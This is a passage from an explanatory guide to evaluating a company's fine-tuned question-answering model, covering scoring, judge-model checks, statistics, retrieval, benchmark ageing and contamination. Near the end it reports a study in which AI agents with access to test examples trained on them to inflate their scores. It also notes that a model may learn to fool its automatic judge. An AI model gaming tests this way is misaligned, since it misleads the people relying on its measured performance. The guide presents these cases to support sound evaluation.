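Having experts mark a sample needn't be expensive either. For *LexRubric* (2026), a test on open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts used a rubric to mark answers to 50 tasks for a total of about $221. Their rankings of the models agreed closely with the judge's. The insurer should also compare individual marks, since the rankings can be similar even when many of the judge's marks are wrong.

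### Should the insurer drop these questions?

After the rewrites and the lists, 12 of the 36 questions are still open. Dropping them would make scoring simpler and cheaper, and researchers sometimes drop contested items. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) cite a method that removes rubric items on which judge models disagree. Removing these items brought the remaining marks closer to those people gave. Han and Kim also left out HealthBench cases in which the physicians were tied. This is reasonable for checking a judge model, because a tie provides no majority to compare with.

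Dropping the open questions removes the cases in which false certainty does harm. Suppose two versions of the fine-tuned model each get 412 of the other 588 questions right. On the 12 open questions, version A presents one side as settled in 10 cases and version B in 2, and both answer the rest correctly. If the 12 are dropped, the two versions get the same score. Yet an employee who asks version A about a refund will often be told of a right or a ban that doesn't exist, with no suggestion to check with anyone.

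Including the 12 open questions in the overall score barely separates the two versions. Version A scores 69.0% and version B 70.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The insurer should report the 12 separately, as the number on which the model was falsely certain. With so few questions, only a large difference between versions is informative. If a version is falsely certain on 9 of the 12, its true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 91%.

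Another way to avoid the extra work would be to let a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which the judges disagree most. Han and Kim tried this with five judge models on three collections of answers that people had already marked. On news summaries, the judges agreed with each other more after the rewriting (by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they came no closer to the experts' ratings. On medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting didn't involve anyone who knew the right reading of the rubric. When the insurer's judges disagree about "a reason beyond the customer's control", the owner of the refund rule has to say what that phrase covers.

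## Scoring the answers and comparing the model before and after

The invented insurer fine-tunes its model in two rounds, using the development set to settle the details of both. It opens the final set only after that, and puts the questions to the original model and to each fine-tuned version. The first round improves the answers by more than chance can explain. The second round changes them less, and whether it makes the model better depends on how the insurer scores the answers and how much it allows for chance.

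### Four marks, and a price for wrong answers

Each answer to the 400 questions on trained facts gets one of four marks:

- **Correct:** it contains everything the reference answer requires and nothing false.
- **Partly correct:** it is true as far as it goes but leaves out something required.
- **Wrong:** it contains a false statement about the matter in question.
- **Abstention:** the model declines to answer.

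An answer that gives the right settlement limit but invents an exception counts as wrong, because an employee may act on the exception. Every version of the model gets the same instruction, which allows it to say it doesn't know.

Suppose correct answers earn 1 point, partly correct ones half a point and abstentions nothing. The insurer can also deduct points for wrong answers:

score = (correct + 0.5 × partly correct − penalty × wrong) ÷ number of questions

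| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Abstention | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round one | 280 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 72.5% | 65% |
| After round two | 300 | 20 | 70 | 10 | 77.5% | 60% |

The model scores higher after the second round if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but lower if the penalty is 1. It now answers many questions on which it used to abstain, and it gets a lot of them wrong. The two versions tie at a penalty of 0.5.

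The size of the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it scores *q* − penalty × (1 − *q*) on average, while abstaining scores 0. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if *q* is greater than penalty ÷ (1 + penalty), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A penalty of 3 might suit questions about approving settlements, where a mistake is expensive, but it would be excessive for questions about parking permits.

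The insurer has to set the penalty before it sees the results, since anyone who knew them could pick a penalty that makes their preferred version of the model win. It should also publish the four counts so that a manager who disagrees with the penalty can apply a different one.

### What partial credit hides

The heating company study by Shi and colleagues shows how much the treatment of partly correct answers matters. Their main figure, the acceptable-answer rate, counts correct and partly correct answers alike. They also report mean correctness, in which a partly correct answer counts half. The share of fully correct answers follows from the two:

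fully correct = 2 × mean correctness − acceptable-answer rate

For the final model, that is 2 × 78.43 − 91.51, or about 65%. The same arithmetic for all three versions gives:

| | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 24.9% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 45.7% | 34.4% | 19.9% | 80.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 26.2% | 8.5% | 91.5% |

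Fine-tuning raised the acceptable-answer rate by 27 points, and reinforcement learning, the second stage, raised it by another 11. The share of fully correct answers rose slightly more in the second stage, by 20 points compared with 18 from fine-tuning. About a third of fine-tuning's gain in acceptable answers came from partly correct ones, whose share fell by 8 points during reinforcement learning. A company deciding whether the second stage was worth its cost would reach a different conclusion depending on which measure it used.

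The researchers also tried another round of reinforcement learning. The headline figure, the acceptable-answer rate, stayed at 91.4%, and fully correct answers rose to about 68%. But the share of answers in which the automatic judges found unsupported facts rose from 15.7% to 20.9%, so the model had apparently become less truthful by that measure.

The UK government applies a stricter rule to its assistant, GOV.UK Chat. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that applies to published government content. Answers rated inaccurate often address only part of the question. The service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest test to 90%, which it attributes to its data scientists' work and better underlying models.

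Shi and colleagues' 91.5% is close to GOV.UK Chat's 90%, but it would be about 65% if only complete answers counted. This difference doesn't show that GOV.UK Chat is the better system, because it answers different questions and has access to the relevant web pages, whereas the heating company's model answered from memory. GOV.UK Chat's reported answer rate for questions within its scope is 88%. If the 90% covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of questions in scope got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

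A strict scoring rule can treat a helpful answer as a failure. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the assistant deliberately gives a partial answer when the published guidance doesn't cover the whole question. The team therefore assesses factual accuracy and factual completeness separately. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the UK technology ministry's official record of the system, lists similar automatic measures called factual precision and factual recall. Precision falls when an answer contains false statements, and recall falls when it leaves out facts it should contain. For the insurer, the same distinction separates "wrong" answers from "partly correct" ones, and it's worth keeping even if managers ask for a single number.

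### Checking a judge model against an expert

Shi and colleagues had two language models score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with the reference answer. If the two scores differed, a third model also scored the answer, and the final score was the median of the three.

To find out how far they could trust this panel, the researchers gave 150 of the fine-tuned model's answers, 50 with each mark, to an expert responsible for interpreting the company's documents. Three answers ended up without an overall mark from the expert. The panel and the expert agreed on whether the answer was acceptable in 133 of the other 147 cases (90.5%, 95% interval 85.7% to 94.6%), with a kappa of 0.796.

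The panel and the expert agreed less often when all three marks were compared separately. They gave the same mark in 103 cases and different marks in 44. Of those 44 disagreements, 30 were about whether an answer was fully or only partly correct. The panel was more generous than the expert in 31 and stricter in 13. So the expert's marks support the acceptable-answer rate fairly well, but the 65% rate for fully correct answers may be too high.

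The panel was worst at detecting unsupported facts, which matters most for truthfulness. When it flagged an answer for containing them, the expert agreed 86.8% of the time (the precision). But the panel flagged only 65.7% of the answers in which the expert found unsupported facts (the recall). These rates imply that the expert found 70 such answers and that the panel flagged 46 of them, plus 7 others. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be from 54% to 76%.

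In this sample, the panel would have reported 53 answers with unsupported facts, while the expert counted 70, about a third more. If the same ratio held for the final model, its 15.7% would become about 21%. But the ratio may not hold for the final model, whose answers the expert did not mark. The same panel also chose the questions for reinforcement learning, picking those whose answers it marked as incorrect. A different model scored the answers during training, which reduces the risk that the final model merely learned to give answers the panel would accept. Only an expert check of the final model's own answers would show how accurate the 15.7% is.

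Shi and colleagues' figures are good evidence that the model gave acceptable answers more often, but weaker evidence of how often it still made things up. The measured change can even be in the wrong direction if the judge detects false statements more easily in one version's answers than in the other's. Suppose the original model makes false statements in 120 answers, many of them clumsy, and the judge detects 80% of them. The fine-tuned model makes false statements in 130 answers, but it has learned to sound like the company's manuals, and the judge detects only 60%. The judge's count falls from 96 to 78, although the true number has risen by 10.

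This is why the insurer has to check its judge on answers from every version it compares. It draws answers at random from those the judge marked wrong and from those it didn't, and gives them to an expert who sees neither the judge's mark nor the version. In a trial on 400 development questions, the judge marks 60 answers as wrong. The expert reads 50 of these and agrees about 45. The expert also reads 50 of the other 340 and finds 4 that are wrong. Scaling both results up gives the estimate:

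wrong answers = 60 × 45/50 + 340 × 4/50 = 54 + 27 = 81

The true rate of wrong answers is therefore about 20%, not 15%. Only 8% of the answers the judge passed were wrong, but it passed so many more than it marked wrong that these misses lower its recall to about two-thirds. A random sample of all 400 answers would have given a less precise estimate, because few of the sampled answers would have been marked "wrong".

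The insurer may not need a judge model for the final set, because comparing an answer with a verified reference answer is much quicker than verifying the reference answer. At two minutes per answer (another planning figure), one expert could mark 400 answers from each of the three versions in 40 hours, for $3,200. The judge model is more useful during development, when the team tests many versions. Experts produced the counts for the insurer's two rounds.

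### Comparing two versions on the same questions

After the second round, the model gives 300 fully correct answers instead of 280, a gain of 5 percentage points. Behind this net figure, 52 answers became correct and 32 stopped being correct. The other 316 stayed as they were and say nothing about which version is better, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the 84 that changed:

gain = (gained − lost) ÷ *n* = (52 − 32) ÷ 400 = 5 points

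standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(84 − 1) ÷ 400 = 2.28 points

95% interval = gain ± 1.96 × standard error = 0.5 to 9.5 points

The standard error measures how much the gain would typically vary between sets of 400 similar questions. If the insurer treated 70% and 75% as results from two unrelated tests, the interval would be −1.2 to 11.2 points. Pairing removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions, which affect both versions equally.

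In Shi and colleagues' second stage, 101 answers became acceptable and 20 became unacceptable. For these counts, the formula gives an interval of 8.5 to 14.4 points for the gain, close to the 8.49 to 14.43 that the researchers found by bootstrapping. In each of 2,000 rounds, a program drew 707 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain.

McNemar's test asks a related question. If the second round had made no real difference, each of the 84 changed answers would have been as likely to improve as to get worse, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

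(|gained − lost| − 1)² ÷ (gained + lost) = 19² ÷ 84 = 4.3

A value this large or larger would arise by chance about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.038). If fewer than about 25 answers have changed, it's better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, as Shi and colleagues did.

The insurer can treat wrong answers the same way. Between the two versions, 54 answers became wrong and 14 stopped being wrong, so the share of wrong answers rose by 10 points, with an interval from 6.1 to 13.9. Of the 54 answers that became wrong, 29 had been abstentions and 20 had been correct.

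### Several questions from the same document

These calculations assume that the results for different questions are independent, but the insurer drew its 400 questions from 100 documents, four from each. If the second round taught the model a muddled version of the glass damage rules, its answers to all four questions from that document may get worse together, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

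The usual correction, called the design effect, depends on the number of questions per document and on the correlation between the changes (+1, 0 or −1) in questions from the same document. With a correlation of 0.2:

design effect = 1 + (questions per document − 1) × correlation = 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6

The 400 questions contain about as much information as 250 independent ones, so the standard error grows by a factor of √1.6. The interval for the gain widens from 0.5–9.5 points to −0.6–10.6 points, which includes zero, and the *p*-value rises from 0.04 to about 0.10. With the same correction, the interval for the rise in wrong answers is 5 to 15 points. The insurer therefore has stronger evidence that the second round made the model less truthful than it has that the round made the model more accurate.

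Shi and colleagues made this check without assuming a correlation. Their program drew 217 times at random from the 217 source documents, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain using every question that belonged to each drawn document. It repeated this procedure 10,000 times. For the first training stage, which had a gain of 27.3 points, the interval was 23.2 to 31.5 by question and 19.7 to 34.2 by document. The wider interval means that the 707 questions gave about as much precision as 230 independent ones would have. Clustering hardly affected the interval for the second stage, which was 8.5 to 14.4 by question and 8.5 to 15.1 by document. Because the effect of clustering can differ this much between two comparisons on the same questions, a company should calculate it each time.

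Spreading the questions over more documents helps. With two questions from each of 200 documents and the same correlation, the design effect would be 1.2 and the insurer's interval 0.1 to 9.9. It can plan the size of a set in advance with this formula, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain:

*n* = 7.85 × (share of answers that change − gain²) ÷ gain² × design effect

If 21% of answers change and the true gain is 5 points, the insurer needs about 650 independent questions, or about 1,040 if it draws four from each document. Its 400 questions are more than enough to detect a gain of 30 points, but too few to detect a gain of 5 points reliably.

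### Running the questions more than once

The same model can give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose each word partly at random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that when researchers ran each task five times with 14 models working as agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), outcomes often differed between identical runs. It argues that nobody should treat a single run as proof of a reliable ability. Two models with the same accuracy may also fail differently. If one always fails on the same questions, the company can warn employees about those subjects, but it can't do this for a model whose failures change from run to run.

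The insurer can run the first-round version twice to see how many answers change without any training between runs. If 36 answers switch between correct and not correct, a good part of the 84 changes after the second round may be random. Running every question five times with each version reduces this noise. Each question then has a difference between the two versions' shares of correct answers, such as 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.4. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions, before any correction for clustering.

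More runs don't replace more questions. Enough runs will show almost exactly how the two versions do on these 400 questions, but a claim about similar questions must also include the uncertainty from which questions the insurer chose, as the intervals above do. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider range of similar ones.

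The full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), demonstrates a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model. The method gave narrower intervals for 22 models on three public tests, but it requires more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also help find faulty questions. With only three versions of one model, the insurer would learn less from this method, and the paired calculation is easier to explain to a board.

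Repeating the test or adding questions doesn't show how much the result would vary if the insurer repeated the training. Training again with the same recipe, but with the examples in a different order, might produce a gain of 2 points or 8. Shi and colleagues completed only one training run per configuration, so their intervals don't include this variation either.

### Why the three groups have separate scores

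The model should answer the 400 questions on trained facts but mostly abstain on the other 200, so a total would add up opposite kinds of behaviour:

| Answers that did what they should | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|
| 400 trained facts | 280 | 300 |
| 120 reserved facts | 90 | 76 |
| 80 later facts | 50 | 44 |
| All 600 | 420 (70%) | 420 (70%) |

In the second round, the model learned more of what it was meant to learn, but it also became more likely to answer questions it couldn't know the answers to. These changes offset each other in the total. The 70% also depends on how many questions the insurer put in each group (400, 120 and 80). With 200 questions in each group and the same success rates, the score would fall from about 69% to 64% after the second round.

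Breaking the results down further, for instance by subject, also makes false positives more likely. With eight subjects and no real change in any of them, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. In Shi and colleagues' study, all eight business areas improved in the second stage, and six had *p*-values below 0.05. After the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, only two were still significant. The insurer can use the subject results for ideas about what to fix, but it should choose in advance the few comparisons it will base a claim on.

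### Testing the system that employees will use

Employees may use the model with retrieval, and the effect of training can be quite different there than in a closed-book test. Shi and colleagues gave all three versions of their model the same five passages per question, chosen by a search through 8,573 company files:

| | Closed-book | With retrieval | Answers that improved | Answers that got worse |
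|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.76% | 72.98% | 198 | 55 |
| After fine-tuning | 80.06% | 76.24% | 76 | 103 |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.51% | 81.75% | 29 | 98 |

Retrieval helped the original model greatly and harmed the final one. The middle version did slightly worse with retrieval, but that difference could be chance. The two training stages together raised the acceptable-answer rate by 39 points without retrieval but by only 9 points with it. A company that tested the final model without retrieval and then deployed it with this search system would have expected 92% of answers to be acceptable, but only 82% would have been.

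The most likely explanation is that irrelevant passages distracted the model from what it had learned. Retrieval lowered the final model's score by only 2.5 points on the 433 questions where at least one of the five passages came from the right business area, but by 21 points on the other 274. This remains a guess, because a passage from the right area may not contain the answer, and the second group of questions may have been harder. Shi and colleagues suggest supplying passages only when the search identifies them as relevant with high confidence.

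This result comes from one search system and a model not trained to use retrieved passages. The questions were also close to the training data, which favours answering from memory. The result therefore doesn't justify using fine-tuned models without retrieval, especially for rules that have changed since the snapshot date. The insurer should test both the original and the fine-tuned model with and without retrieval. If the original model with retrieval does as well as the fine-tuned one with retrieval, the training has added little for employees.

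Other parts of a deployed system can also change the answers. GOV.UK Chat sorts questions by type, asks the user to clarify ambiguous ones, and checks each draft answer for safety. Its developers test the parts individually and the whole system together. The insurer needs both kinds of test, because a poor final answer may come from the search, the model or a filter that blocked a good answer.

### What to put in the results

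NIST's draft guidance on automated tests, AI 800-2, also covers how to report results. NIST took comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026. It is unclear whether a final version has replaced it, so a company should check before citing it. The centre responsible for the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

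According to the comment from Princeton, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty from both the model's randomness and the choice of questions, consider publishing results for individual questions alongside the totals, and qualify their claims. Not all of the insurer's employees can see the confidential questions, but the owners of each subject can see their own questions and the answers, including every answer that got worse.

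A qualified claim about the second round might read: "In October 2026, without access to documents, the model gave fully correct answers to 75% of 400 questions about facts it was trained on, compared with 70% before the second round. The difference is 5 points (95% interval −0.6 to 10.6, allowing for several questions per document). Wrong answers rose from 7.5% to 17.5% (interval for the rise 5 to 15 points). Experts marked all answers without knowing which version of the model gave them. We trained each version once."

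## Keeping the set usable as company knowledge changes

The invented insurer's results describe its model as of October 2026. If the insurer reuses the same 400 questions and reference answers a year later, some of the answers will be out of date. If 1.5% of them change each month, 83.4% (0.985¹²) will still be correct after twelve months, and about 66 of the 400 will not.

Suppose the company gives two models the unrevised test in October 2027. One was trained on current documents and the other on documents from 2026, and each can correctly state 90% of the facts in its own documents.

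| | Model with current knowledge | Model with old knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 334 unchanged facts | 301 | 301 |
| Current answer on the 66 changed facts | 59 | 0 |
| Old answer on the 66 changed facts | 0 | 59 |
| Score against the old reference answers | 75% | 90% |
| True accuracy in October 2027 | 90% | 75% |

If the insurer trusted the test, it would keep the worse model.

### How far public tests have aged

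Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this ageing in five public tests of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions and a search program to look up the current answers in July 2025. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Test | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated answers among these | Outdated answers in the whole test |
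|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 14% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 10% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 20% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 11% | 28% | 3.2% |

The 64% figure for BoolQ is doubtful because it conflicts with the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. The test marked that answer wrong on 17% of the questions and right on 61%, so at most 39% of the reference answers can have been outdated.

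Across eight models, the tests marked 8% to 24% of answers to time-sensitive questions wrong even though those answers were current. GPT-4o-mini gave the most current answers on all five tests, and on four of them it also had the most current answers marked wrong.

Old source passages can also lead a model to give outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, the model Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 points more often than they matched the reference answers. With the passages, they matched current facts 12.2 points less often. The insurer also supplies passages in some of its tests, so it has to update them along with the answers.

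People checked 105 of the answers the search program found, and about 90% were accurate, so some of the "outdated" reference answers may be correct. Jiang and colleagues built the program to measure ageing and don't offer it as a replacement for routine updating. In a typical month, 6 of the insurer's 400 answers change. A lookup with 90% accuracy would find about 5 of the changes, but it could also contradict about 39 of the 394 answers that are still correct. The insurer can therefore use it to choose which answers to check, but shouldn't use it to rewrite them.

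### From a changed passage to a corrected question

The insurer's records already cite a document, a section and a version. Each record also needs an exact copy of the source passage, so that a program can detect when the wording changes.

1. Every night, the program compares each stored passage with the current document.
2. If the passage has changed or disappeared, the program flags every question that depends on it. If only the document's version number has changed, it sets a lower-priority flag, because a new exception may stand elsewhere in the document.
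3. The owner of the subject sees the old and new passages side by side and confirms what the rule now is.
4. The owner and the reviewer decide what happens to the question.
5. If the reference answer changes, two experts answer the question without seeing the new version, as they did for the first drafts.

| Decision | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Only the wording of the passage changed | The manual now says "team lead" and not "team leader" |
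| Revise | The rule changed, and employees need the new one | The settlement limit rises |
| Date | Employees still need the old rule for past cases | The old limit, for claims settled while it applied |
| Retire | The subject has gone, or nobody can confirm an answer | The insurer stops selling bicycle policies |

Suppose version 8 of the claims manual raises the limit in record 217 to 6,000 euros from 1 February 2027. The record keeps all three limits:

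| Valid | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| Until 28 February 2026 | 3,000 euros |
| 1 March 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 5,000 euros |
| From 1 February 2027 | 6,000 euros |

In March 2027, the model whose training data end in June 2026 will probably answer "5,000 euros". Because the record includes the dates, the insurer can count this answer as stale rather than invented.

The work is affordable. Checking 66 revised answers a year costs about $2,100, at 12 minutes per expert for each answer and $80 an hour. If owners also spend five minutes on each of 300 flags, that adds $2,000. By comparison, the first review of the whole set cost $24,800.

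Some subjects need a fixed review date as well. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) classifies questions by how often their answers change and by whether that frequency is constant or depends on circumstances. Premiums that change every January suit a yearly check. Emergency payment rules may stay the same for years and then change twice in the week after a flood, so the insurer should check those after each major event.

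### When to keep an old answer

The insurer keeps an old answer, along with its validity dates, when someone might need it for an audit, a complaint, a lawsuit or a claim under an earlier contract. It can replace answers that nobody is likely to need again, such as last year's procedure for parking permits.

The old answers can also help test whether a model uses dates properly. For each question, *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) stores the current answer, the superseded answer and, for some questions, the verified period in which the old document applied. It then supplies the same old document for a date inside that period and for a later date. The model should give the old answer only for the first date. Suppose the insurer tries this with 50 rules, and the model gives the old answer 47 times for dates inside the period (94%) and 30 times for later dates (60%). The difference of 34 points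 is far below the ideal of 100, which suggests that the model mostly repeats whatever document it receives.

### Changes that no link reveals

The program flags a record only when its linked passage changes, but an answer can become wrong while the passage stays the same. Suppose the board issues a circular requiring a team leader's approval for all water damage claims above 2,000 euros until further notice, and nobody edits the claims manual. The reference answer in record 217 is now wrong, but the program doesn't flag it because the linked passage hasn't changed.

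Other changes escape in similar ways:

- A temporary rule expires on a date that somebody set long ago.
- A court or parliament changes the law, and the company's documents haven't caught up.
- A new document answers one of the 30 questions that no document used to answer. There was no passage to link to.
- An answer depends on two records, such as an approval limit and a staff category, but the question links to only one of them.

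To catch the circular, the insurer also has to compare every new document with the questions. A judge model lists the questions whose answers the document might change, and the owner reads that short list. The insurer also needs calendar reminders for expiry dates, and for legal questions it needs a lawyer to track changes in the law itself.

The insurer can estimate how many stale questions this still misses by rechecking a random sample of unflagged questions. If 3 of 60 are stale, the best estimate is that 5% of all unflagged questions are, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Reading the three closely may also show why they were missed. If all of them trace back to board circulars, for example, the search probably doesn't cover the place where the board publishes them.

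### Comparing scores from different versions

Correcting a question set can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) corrected a 690-task test of workplace agents. They changed the correct answer or the wording of 56 tasks (8%), and changes to the marking affected a few dozen more. One original task was to move a meeting to a time that the task's own instructions ruled out. They ran GPT-4 on both versions, and the corrections alone raised its score from 49% to 57%.

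On the corrected version, GPT-4 scored 57% and Claude Fable 5 scored 98% in 2026, a gain of 41 points. Using GPT-4's original 2024 result of 43% instead would overstate the gain as 55 points.

The insurer should therefore release its revisions together as a numbered version, perhaps once a year. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test for search agents, also describes a yearly update, because fresh facts are scarce and new questions are expensive to produce.

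Suppose version 2 keeps 300 of the 400 questions on trained facts and replaces the other 100. Model A took version 1, and its successor, model B, took version 2:

| | Model A, version 1 | Model B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 shared questions | 246 (82%) | 252 (84%) |
| 100 questions in only one version | 74 (74%) | 60 (60%) |
| All 400 | 320 (80%) | 312 (78%) |

The new model, B, leads by 2 points on the shared questions. Its total is lower because the 100 replacements were harder than the questions they replaced. If the insurer compared only the totals, it would conclude that B is worse.

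The insurer can confirm this by running model A on version 2. If A gets 57 of the replacement questions right, its total is 303 of 400, or 76%, compared with B's 78%. The comparison is fair only if the replacements cover facts in both models' training data.

B's lead is also small. If 30 of the shared answers improved and 24 got worse, the interval for the 2-point gain runs from −2.8 to 6.8 points. The insurer has no evidence of a decline, but it can't yet conclude that B is better.

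Educational testing uses both methods. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the anchors that connect two tests can be questions that appear in both or examinees who take both. Here, the 300 shared questions are anchors, and rerunning model A makes it a common examinee. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that the first and second versions of Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which lack such a link, do not have comparable general scores.

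A rerun requires the old model, so the insurer should keep a copy of it with all its settings. If the insurer rents models from a provider that may withdraw them, it has to rely on anchor questions instead.

Anchor questions that survive a year unchanged tend to concern stable facts, so a comparison based on them may reveal little about rules that change often. They have also had the most time to leak, and a leak would raise the newer model's score on them. The insurer should remove any anchor that has leaked, or whose reference answer it has corrected, before it compares two versions. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) likewise screens anchors before linking two periods, and drops those whose statistical estimates have not settled.

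Anchors can also become too easy. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that a fixed anchor set may contain too few useful questions for a model whose ability is outside the range its builders had in mind. If models A and B both answer 295 of the 300 correctly, the anchors can hardly tell them apart. The insurer should then add harder questions while it can still run both models on them.

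### How questions get into later training data

There is little published evidence on how test questions spread inside a company, but an example shows how they could. Suppose the model incorrectly answers record 217 with "3,000 euros". A tester pastes the question into the staff assistant to try again, then opens a support ticket that gives the correct limit. A colleague adds the case to a wiki page of known failures. An outside vendor's judge model has also received the question and its reference answer. A few months later, the insurer makes new training pairs from its chat logs, tickets and wiki, and the next model trained on them answers record 217 correctly.

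| Route | How the question gets out | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Testers put questions to the assistant that employees use | Run tests from a separate account and exclude its logs from training |
| Support tickets | A ticket quotes the question and the correct answer | Cite only the record number; keep the text in the restricted set |
| Wikis | A results page gives examples of failures | Write new examples for the page; exclude test reports from the document export |
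| Vendor interfaces | A vendor stores the questions and answers it receives | Forbid storage and training in the contract; mark the most sensitive questions on the insurer's own computers |

Song and colleagues note that test material can remain after exact copies are removed, for example in discussion records and distilled samples (training examples based on another model's output). The insurer therefore has to search for duplicates again, including reworded ones, before every new round of fine-tuning. It can also put a random code in each file of the question set and search the training data for that code. This search can find a copied file but not a question that somebody retyped.

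A contract is a weaker control than the others because the insurer can't inspect a vendor's training data. The insurer should at least record which vendor received which questions and when. If a vendor's next model does unusually well on exactly those questions, the insurer can use the records to trace the possible leak.

Telling people or AI agents to leave the test alone is not enough. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models by trial and error. One experiment gave the agents full access to the test examples and told them to maximise the test score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points where the test score had improved, it was more than 10% better than the score on separate data, often because the agents had trained on test examples. In the main experiments, the examples were kept out of the agents' workspace and the agents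 could only submit a model and receive a result. No such gap appeared. The insurer can set up its final set the same way, so that the tuning team submits a model and never handles the questions.

That arrangement conflicts with the wish to fix mistakes. If the model gives the wrong approval limit, the head of household claims will want to see the answer and correct its cause, and should be able to. Once someone adds training pairs to fix that failure, the question is no longer independent evidence about the model. The insurer should fix the mistake, move the question to the development set and write a replacement.

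### Wear from repeated use

A question set can also become unreliable without any leak if a team keeps using its scores to choose what to do next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could predict the labels of new data with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that seemed predictive in the training data, kept those that also seemed predictive in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest. This combination appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out data. The analyst had used the held-out data only to check measurements, but keeping the ones that passed favored those that matched the held-out labels by chance.

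*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false gains. The best of several candidates often scores highest partly by luck, and a long series of tests makes at least one mistake likely. Later candidates also build on earlier results from the same set, which ordinary statistical corrections don't account for.

In one experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and changes were accepted based on their scores on the same 2,000 examples. Simply accepting the best-scoring change led to about 390 acceptances over 30 runs, 75 of which brought no improvement on 50,000 fresh examples. With the worst method tested, 20.7% of accepted changes brought no improvement. The final programs still scored 7 points higher than the original on fresh data, and the reused examples overstated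 this gain by only about 0.4 points.

Their own method had no false acceptances and reached almost the same final result. It tells whoever proposes the changes only whether a change was accepted, and it demands stronger evidence as the decisions accumulate. For one candidate at a time, the permitted error probability for a decision is:

permitted error = *α* ÷ [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *C*(*t* − 1, *p*)]

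Here *α* is the total risk of ever accepting a false improvement, *t* is the number of the decision, and *p* is the number of changes accepted so far. *C*(*t* − 1, *p*) counts the ways in which those acceptances could have fallen among the earlier decisions. (The formula leaves out a share of the error that the full method uses to estimate the size of the gain.)

Suppose the insurer accepts a total risk of 5%, and 84 of its 400 answers change each time, as they did between its first two rounds of fine-tuning. For the first decision, the permitted error is 1.25%, and a new version needs 53 improved answers against 31 that got worse, a gain of 5.5 points. For the tenth decision, after three acceptances, the permitted error is about 1 in 3.7 million, and a new version needs 65 improved answers against 19 that got worse, a gain of 11.5 points. By that standard, 400 questions can support only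 a few decisions about small improvements. The calculation also treats the questions as independent, so the requirement would be stricter if several questions came from one document.

This guarantee protects against the worst case, but ordinary reuse often does much less harm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from repeated use. When researchers built fresh versions of two well-known image tests, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of that fall to differences between the old and new images. In Bertran and colleagues' main experiments, scores on reused and separate data stayed close in all eight tasks.

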